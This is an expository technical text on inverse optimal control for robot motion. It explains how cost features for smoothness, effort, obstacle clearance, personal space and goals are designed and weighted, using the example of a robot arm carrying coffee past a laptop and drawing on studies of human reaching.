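# Feature design and cost functions in continuous inverse optimal control

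## Recovering a cost function from demonstrated movements

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is the problem of inferring, from recorded movements, the cost function that those movements minimise. A cost function assigns a number to every possible movement, with lower numbers for better movements. Ordinary optimal control solves the reverse problem of computing the movement from a known cost function. Machine learning researchers call IOC inverse reinforcement learning and usually write it with a reward function, which is the cost function with its sign reversed. In most practical work, the cost is a weighted sum of competing terms, and the weights are the unknowns. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) similarly defines the problem as recovering an objective, or the weights of its terms, from measured states and controls.

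Roboticists use IOC because people can often perform a task without being able to write down its cost function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify the weights on these factors.

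A robot could also copy the driver's actions directly, without a cost function, but this can fail when the situation changes. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert did. That doesn't help it decide what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. If it had learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it could still plan a route.

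### The cup and the laptop

As an example, a robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, past an open laptop and a person in a chair. Versions of this task are common in the field. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses an arm that brings a mug from the top of a cabinet to a table beside a seated person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a seven-jointed arm that moves a coffee cup near a laptop and a person.

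The *state* x_t lists the arm's joint angles and joint velocities at time step t, which makes fourteen numbers for seven joints. The *control* u_t is the set of torques that the motors apply at that step. The *dynamics* are the physical rule that determines the next state from the current state and control, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The problem is continuous because states and controls take real values rather than values from a finite list. The laptop and the person are part of the setting and stay still during one movement.

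A *trajectory*, written τ, is the whole sequence of states and controls over one movement:

τ = (x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, …, x_T)

Given the starting state, the controls determine everything else, because the dynamics fix each next state in turn.

A *feature* is a measured property of a trajectory that the cost may depend on. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, use the standard form, a sum over time steps plus an optional term for the final state:

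Φ_k(τ) = Σ_t φ_k(x_t, u_t) Δt + ψ_k(x_T)

Here k numbers the features, Δt is the length of a time step, and the sum runs from the first step to the last but one. Motor effort needs only the sum, since the arm spends effort all the way. Whether the cup ends up on the table needs only the final term. Closeness to the laptop builds up for as long as the cup is near it, so a quick close pass and a slow pass further off can come to the same total. (The exact formula for each feature is a design choice with consequences of its own.)

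The cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features:

C(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w_1Φ_1(τ) + … + w_KΦ_K(τ)

Each *weight* w_k sets how much its feature counts. Mehrdad and colleagues require the weights to be zero or positive, so every feature has to measure something undesirable. To keep the cup away from the laptop, the feature must therefore grow as the cup gets closer, whereas a designer working with rewards could use the distance itself.

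As a hypothetical example, suppose the arm has only two options. The direct path takes 2 units of effort and scores 3 for closeness to the laptop, while the detour takes 3 units of effort and scores 1 for closeness. With both weights at 1, the direct path has a cost of 5 and the detour 4, so the arm takes the detour. If the weight on effort rises to 3, the costs become 9 and 10, and the arm takes the direct path. IOC is the reverse problem of inferring the weights after someone has guided the cup along the detour.

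### A model of imperfect demonstrators

If people moved perfectly, it would be enough to look for weights under which the demonstrated trajectory beats every alternative. They don't. A hand wobbles, a driver misses a turn, and there may be no useful weights at all that make the recorded movement exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating the demonstration as a random draw in which cheap trajectories are likelier than expensive ones. In cost form their model is

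p(τ) = exp(−w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Two trajectories with equal cost are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. In the two-path example with both weights at 1, the detour's cost is one unit lower, so the model gives it a probability of 73% and the direct path 27%. Doubling both weights changes these probabilities to 88% and 12%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the demonstrator picks the lower-cost path.

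The name comes from the principle Ziebart and colleagues used to derive the model. Many probability distributions over trajectories share the same average feature values. Of these, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference among trajectories beyond what those averages require.

The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(−w·Φ(τ)) over every trajectory the arm could follow. In continuous spaces, algorithms have to approximate it. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses a Gaussian around each demonstration, while *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) uses a set of sampled trajectories.

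### What the fitted weights match

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated trajectory, τ*, as probable as possible. It is easier to work with the logarithm:

log p(τ*) = −w·Φ(τ*) − log Z(w)

To improve the weights, an algorithm needs the gradient of this expression, the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest. The first term contributes −Φ(τ*). For the second, differentiate Z(w) = ∫ exp(−w·Φ(τ)) dτ under the integral sign, which gives −∫ Φ(τ) exp(−w·Φ(τ)) dτ. Dividing by Z(w) turns the exponentials back into probabilities, so the gradient of log Z(w) is minus the average feature vector under the model, written E_w[Φ]. Putting the two together:

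∇ log p(τ*) = E_w[Φ] − Φ(τ*)

This is the model's expected features minus the demonstrated features. (Ziebart and colleagues have the two terms the other way round, because they work with rewards.)

In the earlier two-path example, with both weights at 1 and the detour as the demonstration, the expected values under the model are 2.73 for effort and 1.54 for closeness. The demonstration has values of 3 and 1, so the gradient is about −0.27 for effort and +0.54 for closeness. The person accepted more effort and stayed farther from the laptop than expected under these weights, so the algorithm lowers the weight on effort and raises the weight on closeness. It then recomputes the expected values and repeats the update.

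With several demonstrations, their average feature vector takes the place of Φ(τ*). The log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so there are no lesser peaks to get stuck on, and at the maximum the gradient is zero:

E_w[Φ] = average of Φ over the demonstrations

If the person takes the detour three times out of four, the average effort is 2.75 and the average closeness 1.5, and the fitted model gives the detour a probability of exactly three quarters. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that maximising entropy and maximising likelihood lead to this same matching condition. In practice the match is only approximate. If every demonstration is the detour, the model's averages approach the demonstrated ones only as the weights grow without limit, so algorithms usually add a penalty on large weights. Requiring non-negative weights can also prevent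 an exact match, as can errors in approximating Z(w).

The condition uses nothing else about the demonstrations. Suppose the person always carries the cup behind the laptop, even though a route in front of it would have the same effort and closeness. The fitted model gives the two routes equal probability, and more demonstrations would not change that. Averaging also discards information. Someone who alternates between very wide and very close passes can have the same average closeness as someone who always keeps to the middle. If their other averages also match, the two people get the same weights.

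Ziebart and colleagues' taxi data give some idea of how well feature averages can account for drivers' choices. They described the routes of 25 Pittsburgh drivers with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. On trips not used to fit the model, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. The feature-based model matched at least 90% of the route's length on only 53% of trips. Some of the shortfall must come from inconsistency among drivers, which no cost function would remove, and some probably comes from considerations that the 22 features leave out, but the scores can't be used to separate the two.

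For some purposes, a robot only needs to match the demonstrator's average features. Abbeel and Ng proved that if the demonstrator's true cost is a weighted sum of the same features, a robot whose average features are close to the demonstrator's does nearly as well by that true cost. The average cost is the true weights times the average features, so when the average features agree, the average costs agree whatever the true weights are, and the robot doesn't need to find them. But the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the true cost is a weighted sum of those features.

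### Why designers supply features

Without features to restrict the search, far too many cost functions fit the demonstrated movements. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and identified its size as a key problem. The set includes the function that is zero everywhere, under which every movement is optimal.

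The maximum entropy model rules out a cost function that is zero everywhere, because that function makes the demonstration no more likely than any other movement. Squared distance from the demonstrated path is a more plausible candidate, since it makes the demonstration perfectly optimal. But a robot arm that minimises this cost while carrying coffee will run straight into a laptop placed on the path. Abbeel and Ng raised this objection to earlier work that penalised a robot arm for straying from a recorded trajectory. The method works when the task is to reproduce the trajectory, but it is useless for highway driving, where the traffic is different every time.

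A short list of features rules out such candidates, because no weighted sum of effort, cup tilt and closeness to the laptop can reward a path merely for being the recorded one. The choice of features also adds knowledge that a few demonstrations could not supply, such as that laptops matter and the colour of the table does not. Finn and colleagues found some very specific features in earlier systems, including the distance of a table tennis ball from the opponent's elbow and an indicator for driving on the grass. They regarded designing such features as an engineering burden and used a neural network instead. Mehrdad and colleagues kept the weighted sum because standard optimal control solvers can use it directly and people can read the weights.

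A designer who fixes the features in advance assumes they capture what the demonstrator cares about. Whether this assumption holds depends on three things.

The chosen family of cost functions limits which preferences can be recovered. Merker and colleagues give their simulated arm four relevant features for the coffee task: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person, and how upright the cup is. If the person also minds the arm blocking her view of the screen, no choice of four weights will capture that preference. The way the features combine also matters. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted seven features to the reaching movements of 15 people and let the weights change during each movement. The average joint error was 9.6 degrees, against 15.4 degrees in an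 earlier analysis of the same recordings with constant weights. The fitting method also changed, so the richer family of cost functions may not account for all of the improvement.

In the two-path example, the demonstrations do not determine a unique pair of weights. The detour has a probability of three quarters whenever twice the closeness weight minus the effort weight equals ln 3. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

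Reoptimisation tests whether a learned cost holds in new situations. The laptop is moved, or the arm starts from a different shelf, and a new movement is planned with the learned cost. A cost can fail this test even when the features are right. In their 2025 simulations, Mehrdad and colleagues steered a point past obstacles to a goal. They generated each demonstration from known weights on the same features the algorithms would use, so the algorithms could represent the true cost. One older method still learned a cost that did not avoid the obstacles. Another, in a scene with four obstacles, put so much weight on avoidance that a point starting behind them never reached the goal. The costs learned by Mehrdad and colleagues' own method passed the test from new starting points.

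The features can also become outdated. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that carries coffee across a table after someone has moved the laptop. The robot's distance-to-laptop feature still uses the laptop's old position, so the robot plans a path too close to the laptop, and a person has to push the arm away.

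## Features for smoothness and effort

Some features in the coffee task depend on where the laptop and the person are, while others describe only the movement, such as how fast the arm travels, how abruptly it speeds up, and how hard its motors work. Many of the formulas used today for these movement features come from 1980s research on human arm movements.

Smoothness features depend only on where each part of the arm is at each moment. Effort features also depend on the forces needed to produce that motion, so they vary with the arm's mass, gravity and whatever the hand is carrying. If the hand carries a full kettle instead of a coffee cup and the arm repeats exactly the same motion, every smoothness feature keeps its value, while the effort features normally increase.

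### Definitions

Here q is the vector of joint angles, p is the position of the hand and u is the vector of joint torques. A prime denotes a time derivative, so q′ is joint velocity, q″ is joint acceleration and q‴ is joint jerk. ‖q′‖² is the sum of the squared joint velocities.

| Feature | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | ∫ ‖q′‖² dt, or ∫ ‖p′‖² dt at the hand | High speed |
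| Squared acceleration | ∫ ‖q″‖² dt, or ∫ ‖p″‖² dt | Hard starts, stops and turns |
| Squared jerk | ∫ ‖q‴‖² dt, or ∫ ‖p‴‖² dt | Abrupt changes in acceleration |
| Squared torque | ∫ ‖u‖² dt | Large torques, including those that hold the arm up |
| Torque change | ∫ ‖u′‖² dt | Abrupt changes in torque |
| Mechanical energy | ∫ abs(q′·u) dt | Work by the motors, in driving and in braking |

Squaring a quantity penalises one large burst more than several small ones with the same total, so minimising the squared feature spreads the quantity over the available time. An energy feature uses the absolute value of power instead, because the motors add energy to the arm as it speeds up and remove it as it brakes. Without friction, the two cancel exactly for any level movement that starts and ends at rest.

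The features differ most clearly for an arm that holds a cup still. Velocity, acceleration, jerk, torque change and energy are all zero, but the total squared torque keeps growing. Holding up a half-kilogram cup 60 cm from the shoulder requires a shoulder torque of about 3 newton-metres, which adds about 9 units to the total every second.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, simulated a two-jointed arm that minimised one feature at a time. The arm started almost straight down and had 1.2 seconds to reach a point in front of it. With squared torque as the cost, the arm first swung backwards so that gravity would help it. With squared hand velocity, the hand moved to the target in a straight line. Minimising torque change avoided the swings in torque. An arm that swings backwards is unsuitable for tasks such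 as carrying coffee past a seated person, so squared torque would make a poor cost on its own.

Smoothness at the joints also differs from smoothness at the hand. Take an arm with a 25 cm upper arm and a 35 cm forearm, stretched out straight. Turning the elbow at one radian per second moves the hand at 0.35 m/s, and turning the shoulder at the same rate moves it at 0.60 m/s. Squared joint velocity is 1 in both cases, but squared hand velocity is 0.12 for the elbow and 0.36 for the shoulder. When the arm carries a full cup of coffee, smoothness at the hand matters more, because the coffee responds to the cup's acceleration. But a feature that measures only hand motion doesn't penalize a seven-jointed arm for swinging its elbow while the hand moves smoothly.

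### One metre in one second

Suppose the hand has to move 1 m along a straight line in 1 s, starting and ending at rest. Writing x for its position, here are two ways to do it:

x = 3t² − 2t³

x = 10t³ − 15t⁴ + 6t⁵

The first path, a cubic, has velocity 6t − 6t² and acceleration 6 − 12t. The second, a quintic, has velocity 30t² − 60t³ + 30t⁴ and acceleration 60t − 180t² + 120t³. Squaring these and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the features. For example, the cubic's squared-acceleration feature is ∫ (6 − 12t)² dt = 36 − 72 + 48 = 12.

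| Feature | Cubic | Quintic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| Squared acceleration | 12 | 17.1 |
| Squared jerk during the movement | 144 | 720 |

The cubic has the lower value in every row, and no path that starts and ends at rest has a lower squared acceleration. However, its acceleration jumps from 0 to 6 m/s² when the hand starts moving, and from −6 m/s² back to 0 when it stops. If acceleration must start and end at zero, only the quintic qualifies, and its squared jerk of 720 is the lowest possible under that requirement.

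The cubic's score of 144 leaves out the jumps in acceleration at the start and end of the movement. Whether a jerk feature counts them depends on how the designer computes it. With a sample every 0.01 s, a jump of 6 m/s² in one step registers as a jerk of 600 m/s³ and adds 600² × 0.01 = 3,600 to the score. If the recording includes a moment of rest before and after the movement, the cubic scores about 7,300, far worse than the quintic. If the recording starts and stops with the movement, the cubic's score is only a fifth of the quintic's.

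To include effort, suppose the hand is a 1 kg mass sliding on a level surface without friction. Force is mass times acceleration, so on the quintic path squared force is 17.1 and squared force change is 720. Accelerating the mass to its top speed of 1.875 m/s takes 1.76 joules, and stopping it removes the same amount, so the total absolute work is 3.5 joules. Doubling the mass doubles the absolute work and quadruples the other two values.

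For a single mass, squared force change is squared jerk times the mass squared, so minimising either one gives the same path. Recordings of such movements at a fixed duration therefore cannot show which one the demonstrator was minimising. The two features favour different paths only when the dynamics are more complicated, as in an arm whose inertia depends on its posture.

Halving the duration doubles velocity and multiplies acceleration by four and jerk by eight. Their squares increase by factors of 4, 16 and 64, but the integral covers half as much time, so the three features increase by factors of 2, 8 and 32. In general, for a distance D and duration T, they scale as D²/T, D²/T³ and D²/T⁵.

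The same weights therefore balance the features differently at different speeds. With a weight of 1 on squared acceleration and 1/42 on squared jerk, the two terms each contribute 17.1 to the cost of the one-second quintic. In the half-second version they contribute 137 and 549, so jerk counts four times as much as acceleration. Units cause a similar problem. Measuring the hand's position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies all the hand features by 10,000 and leaves the joint features unchanged. Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021), in *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, multiplied their torque-change feature by 0.001 for this reason. A raw weight alone is a poor measure of how much a demonstrator cares about something, so designers often normalise features before combining them.

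### Minimum jerk and minimum torque change

The quintic is the solution to the minimum jerk model, which Flash and Hogan proposed in 1985 to explain how people reach. Morasso had found a few years earlier that people who move a hand between two targets follow a roughly straight path with a bell-shaped speed profile, even though their joint angles change very differently across the workspace. This suggested that people plan the motion of the hand and let the joints follow. Flash and Hogan's cost was half the integral of squared hand jerk. For a hand that starts and stops with zero velocity and acceleration, the motion that minimizes this cost is a straight line with the quintic's timing, whatever the distance and duration.

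Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989), in *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement*, thought it strange that the best movement should have nothing to do with the arm's length, its load or outside forces. They replaced hand jerk with torque change. (Neither quantity fits a cost that uses only the state and torques at one time step. Uno and colleagues got around this by counting torque as part of the state and treating its rate of change as the control.)

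For reaches between points in front of the body, the two models make almost the same predictions. Uno and colleagues therefore looked for situations where they differ, and measured people's movements there:

- In long reaches from an arm stretched out sideways to a point in front, minimum jerk predicts a straight path and minimum torque change a gently curved one. Almost all of the paths that 16 people produced were curved, and all the curves bent the predicted way.
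- In reaches through an intermediate point, the experimenters placed that point either beyond the straight line or the same distance on the near side of it. Minimum jerk predicts mirror-image paths with identical speeds. People's speed had one peak on the far route and two on the near one, as minimum torque change predicts.
- With a spring pulling on the hand, minimum jerk still predicts a straight path. After some practice, people settled on a curved path similar to the torque-change prediction.

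These are better tests than a fit to ordinary reaches, because the model had to predict changes in the path. But its success was partly luck. Ten years later, a group that included Uno and Kawato reported in *Quantitative Examinations of Internal Representations for Arm Trajectory Planning* (Nakano, Imamizu and colleagues, 1999) that the original calculations had used too much inertia and too little viscosity. The two errors together happened to give nearly the right paths, but correcting either one alone gave paths nothing like human ones.

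Nakano and colleagues kept the idea but used the torque commanded of the muscles, including the part needed to overcome viscosity. In recordings of 400 movements per person, this version fitted better than hand jerk, joint jerk or torque change without viscosity. It also correctly predicted that slower movements would curve more. However, they also list several experiments that altered the forces on the arm and favoured planning in terms of motion alone. They suggest that the results depend on how well people had learned the new forces.

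Effort features carry the same risk, since torques calculated from the wrong masses give the wrong feature values. A robot's masses may be well known, but those of a human demonstrator have to be estimated. If a person demonstrates with their own arm, the designer must also choose between using the person's effort and the effort the robot would need for the same path.

### Single costs and combined costs

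*Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) examines whether people minimise one of these quantities or a mixture. Many models predict similar paths for reaches to a fixed point, so the experiment used a tall vertical bar that people could touch at any height. Twenty people looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it. Each person did this 20 times from each of five starting postures, which gave 2,000 movements.

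The analysis started from eight candidate costs, including hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, torque change and energy. An outer search set the weights on these costs, and an inner search computed the best movement under those weights. The outer search then adjusted the weights to bring the computed movement closer to the person's average path. On average, energy made up about 40% of the resulting cost and joint smoothness about 35%. Fifteen of the 20 people fitted this pattern.

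These percentages are contributions to the total cost, which can differ greatly from the weights. For the most typical person, a feature based on kinetic energy had the second-largest weight but generally contributed less than 1% of the cost.

Berret and colleagues then applied the same mixture of energy and joint acceleration to every participant and compared it with each cost alone. From two of the postures, joint acceleration predicted paths that curved in the wrong direction, while energy predicted paths that curved in the right direction but too much. The mixture predicted about the right curvature and had the smallest overall difference from the recorded paths. However, joint acceleration alone best predicted where people would touch the bar, with an error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture and 11 cm for energy. The mixture also had an advantage in the comparison because its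 weights came from the same people's movements.

Other data show less benefit from combining costs. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) reports an average error of 5.5 cm for a combined cost, 6.2 cm for a cost based only on motion, and 15.5 cm for one based only on energy. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence against using energy alone, but whether adding energy to a smoothness cost helps depends on the task.

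In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) reused the bar-touching recordings and let the weights change during the reach. Their preliminary study included two of the 20 people. For each starting posture, they used ten of one person's trials to learn weights on seven features, then tested the weights on that person's other ten trials and on all 20 of the second person's trials.

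| Average joint-angle error (degrees) | Constant weights | Six phases | Eight phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trials | 10.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Same person, other trials | 10.9 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Second person | 11.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

With changing weights, the average error on new movements was about 8 degrees. The improvement over constant weights carried over to the second person. This is some evidence against overfitting, which is a risk because eight phases require 56 weights for each posture. The improvement from using eight phases instead of six did not carry over. The error also varied widely by starting posture, from 2.8 to 13.6 degrees on the first person's unused trials with eight phases.

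Joint acceleration had the dominant weight, especially at the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues interpret this as a strategy for starting smoothly and stopping precisely. But their optimisation already requires the arm to start and finish at rest, so the acceleration weight can explain only how gradually the arm speeds up and slows down.

### Whether people minimise these quantities

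The two analyses of the bar-touching data differ on the importance of energy. Berret and colleagues found it to be the largest part of the cost, whereas Mehrdad and colleagues found only a marginal role for it, in three of the five postures. They suggest that different normalisation may explain the difference. Their use of training data from only one person may also matter. If normalisation can determine whether energy appears in the recovered cost, the weights do not directly show what a person's brain minimises.

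Correlated features also make it harder to trust the recovered weights. In simulations by Bečanović and colleagues, some recovered weights were far from the true ones even though the movements still matched. They attribute this to pairs of features that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk.

A person can also move smoothly without caring about smoothness. Berret and colleagues mention that the minimum variance model, in which people try to reduce the scatter of their endpoints, also predicts ordinary reaches well. Noise in the muscles grows with the size of the command, so violent movements are less accurate. Someone who cared only about hitting the target would avoid large bursts of force. An IOC algorithm with a jerk feature but no accuracy feature would then probably put a large weight on jerk.

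Stronger evidence comes from changing the conditions or measuring the quantity directly. The spring and intermediate-point experiments changed the conditions, and they suggest that people take the dynamics of their arms into account. As examples of direct measurement, Rebula and colleagues cite studies of walking in which people had to change their step width, step length or arm swing. All of these changes used more metabolic energy than the person's preferred gait. This supports the idea that people economise on energy in steady walking, but it does not show that they minimise the mechanical-energy formula above, or that they economise on energy in a half-second reach.

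A few of these features describe reaching movements well, but the evidence does not establish whether people minimise any of them. This is harder to settle if features can be combined because, as Berret and colleagues acknowledge, a theory in which the brain can mix different costs for each task could explain almost any result.

A cost that only describes the demonstrated motion can still be useful to a robot if the new task resembles the demonstrations. Suppose someone carries full cups slowly and smoothly to avoid spilling coffee, and the only relevant feature is hand acceleration. The learned cost will work well for other full cups, but it will also make the robot carry empty cups just as carefully, because it has no feature that represents the coffee.

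## Features for obstacle clearance and distance to the goal

A cost with only smoothness and effort terms produces the same path wherever the laptop is. For the arm to go around the laptop, the cost needs a feature that depends on the distance between them. It also needs to represent where the cup should end up.

### Clearance penalties

The simplest clearance feature is a *hinge*, which grows as the arm approaches the obstacle:

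max(0, L − d)

d is the distance to the obstacle, and L is a radius that the designer picks. The hinge is zero outside the radius and rises linearly as d falls below L. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) uses a hinge with a radius of 30 cm for a laptop, where d is the horizontal distance from the robot's hand. Height doesn't affect the penalty, so a cup high above the laptop is penalized as much as one just over the keyboard, which makes sense if the concern is spilt coffee.

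Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, in *CHOMP*, describe a trajectory optimiser that starts with a rough path and repeatedly adjusts it to lower its cost. The starting path may run straight through an obstacle, so the optimiser needs a penalty that still points the way out. They use the *signed distance*, which is positive outside the obstacle, zero at its surface and negative inside. They also round off the hinge's corner at L:

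- L/2 − d, if d is negative
- (L − d)² / 2L, if d is between 0 and L
- 0, if d is greater than L

A third option is a Gaussian bump, exp(−βd²), where d is the distance to the obstacle's centre and β sets the width. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for a robot arm that carries objects past an obstacle.

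The table compares the three for a very small obstacle, with L = 0.3 m and β = 20 per square metre.

| Distance | Hinge | Smoothed signed distance | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.30 | 0.150 | 1.00 |
| 10 cm | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.82 |
| 20 cm | 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.45 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 40 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 60 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

At a point 5 cm inside a larger obstacle, the hinge is 0.35 and the smoothed penalty is 0.20. Both keep rising with depth, so the optimiser can move the path towards the surface. The Gaussian is nearly flat around the obstacle's centre, so its gradient barely moves a path through the middle in either direction.

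### The radius is a preference too

Beyond L, the hinge is zero. It makes no difference whether the cup passes the laptop at 31 cm or at 2 m.

Suppose the straight path runs directly over the laptop, and swinging the cup out by d metres adds d² units of effort. With a weight of 1 on effort and w on a 30 cm hinge, the cost is

d² + w · max(0, 0.3 − d)

Inside the radius, the cost is lowest at d = w/2. Weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give clearances of 10, 20 and 30 cm. Any weight above 0.6 also gives 30 cm, because moving farther out adds effort without reducing any other cost.

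No weight will therefore reproduce the path of someone who keeps the cup 50 cm away. Because this person makes extra effort, fitting the maximum entropy model will raise the weight on closeness and lower the weight on effort, but a robot that plans with the learned cost will still pass at 30 cm.

The weight can't correct this because it only scales the hinge, whereas L changes its shape. The same is true of β in the Gaussian. An algorithm could fit L along with the weights, but the likelihood might then have several peaks. Another option is to include several hinges with different radii. Their weighted sum can follow many curves, though only out to the largest radius.

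People seem to prefer different distances from obstacles. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024), demonstrators taught a robot to stay out of the space in front of its operator. The learned zone was broader than the preset one. The paper attributes this to a preference for more distance, but a learning method that blurs the edges of the zone could have a similar effect. Avaei and colleagues let 14 people choose their own preferences, which included keeping close to the obstacle. Their method can represent this preference because the weight on the Gaussian can be positive or negative.

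### Hand, elbow or whole body

As with smoothness, a clearance feature that measures only the hand does not constrain the elbow, which can then swing over the laptop. If a person pushes the elbow away, the hand may not move, in which case the feature's value would not change.

Designers can avoid this by applying the penalty at several points. In *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments*, Ribeiro, Paes and Macharet (2025) plan for a wheeled robot with an arm, adding up penalties at the base, the tips of the arm's links and the ends of the object it carries. Each point has its own weight, so a designer can keep a hazardous load further from people than the robot itself. Earlier planners kept only the base out of people's personal space, so the arm or the load could still intrude. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*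 (2021), on robots that feed people, applies a comfort cost to the food, the fork and the entire robot.

Ratliff and colleagues sum the penalty over the whole body, which they approximate with spheres and capsules. This makes the calculation fast, because a sphere's clearance is at least the distance from its centre to the nearest obstacle, minus its radius. But the sum gives more weight to parts of the body with more points. If the forearm has ten points and the hand has two, the forearm counts for more unless the designer corrects for it.

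### Personal space

Around people, direction matters as well as distance. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* stretches the hinge so that it reaches three times as far in front of a person as to the side:

max(0, 0.3 − √((a/3)² + b²))

Here a is the hand's distance in front of the person and b is its distance to the side, both in metres. The penalty starts at 90 cm in front and 30 cm to the side.

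Ribeiro and colleagues use a Gaussian penalty around a person, with a width of 2 m in front, 1.33 m to the sides and 1 m behind. They set values of 0.2 or less to zero. Two metres away, the penalty is 0.61 in front of the person, 0.32 to the side and zero behind.

The right shape also depends on what the person is doing. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) uses an asymmetric Gaussian for someone walking but a circular one for someone standing, because the asymmetric one would let a robot pass uncomfortably close behind. It also notes that a robot has to enter a person's space to hand them something. If the arm in the coffee task has to give the cup to the seated person, a personal-space feature that suited the trip to the table will penalize the handover.

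### Speed and clearance

The feature sums closeness over time, so the arm can lower the total by moving faster. Suppose the cup travels 60 cm while staying 20 cm from the laptop, where the hinge is 0.1. At 0.3 m/s this takes two seconds and adds 0.2 to the feature, while at 0.6 m/s it takes one second and adds 0.1.

To avoid this, Ratliff and colleagues multiply the penalty by the speed of each body point. This turns the sum over time into a sum over distance travelled, which is 0.06 at either speed. Whether this is an improvement depends on the person's preference. Someone worried about a slow drip onto the keyboard may well want the cup to pass quickly, but someone sitting next to the arm probably doesn't.

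Avaei and colleagues found a related problem with features that reward certain regions. The arm slowed down in those regions to collect more reward, and when a feature rewarded high speed, the path became longer. They dealt with both effects by choosing the path first and the speed along it afterwards, but their method can't take joint velocities and accelerations into account.

### Goal terms

There are three common ways to get the cup to its target position, g:

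- A running cost adds up the squared distance to the target over the whole movement, ∫ ‖p − g‖² dt.
- A final-state cost counts only the squared distance at the end, ‖p_T − g‖².
- A fixed endpoint requires p_T = g and adds nothing to the cost.

The running cost rewards speed. Take the quintic path from the minimum jerk model, over a distance of 1 m in T seconds. The running cost comes to 0.39T, and the squared acceleration to 17.1/T³. If the hand then stays at the target, it adds nothing more to either. With a weight of A on distance and B on acceleration, the total is

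0.39 A T + 17.1 B / T³

The cost is lowest when T⁴ = 131 B/A, where T is the duration of the movement, A is the distance weight and B is the acceleration weight. If someone takes one second to move, the fitted distance weight will be about 131 times the acceleration weight.

But the person may just want to finish soon, and not care how far the cup is from the target along the way. A cost of 51B for each second of movement would also make one second the best duration, so a single reach can't distinguish between the two explanations, though reaches of different lengths could. The costs on running distance and squared acceleration both grow with the square of the reach's length, so their best balance gives every reach the same duration. With a cost on time instead of running distance, a reach that covers four times the distance takes twice the time.

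The running cost also penalises detours, because they keep the cup away from the target for longer. A high weight on this cost can therefore make the cup pass closer to the laptop.

A final-state cost avoids these effects but makes the arm stop short of the goal. Suppose the hand has one second to move along a quintic path towards a goal one metre away, with a weight of 1 on squared acceleration and w on the squared final distance to the goal. The lowest-cost movement covers a fraction w/(w + 17.1) of the metre. The hand gets halfway when w = 17.1, and w must be about 1,700 for it to get within a centimetre of the goal.

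If the endpoint of a movement is fixed, the hand always reaches it. CHOMP fixes every joint angle at both ends of the movement. This can be too strict, because a seven-jointed arm can hold a cup in the same place with many different postures. In *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson predict how people will reach for things. They don't know the final posture in advance, so they fix only the final position of the hand.

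### Constraints instead of costs

A designer can also make clearance a hard constraint, d ≥ L. In the earlier example, the arm then minimises d² subject to d ≥ 0.3 m, which gives a clearance of 30 cm.

At that point, effort still pulls the path inwards, because it rises at a rate of 2d = 0.6 units per metre of clearance. The constraint has to balance this pull, and the size of the balancing term, here 0.6, is the constraint's *multiplier*. The multiplier is zero whenever the path doesn't touch the boundary.

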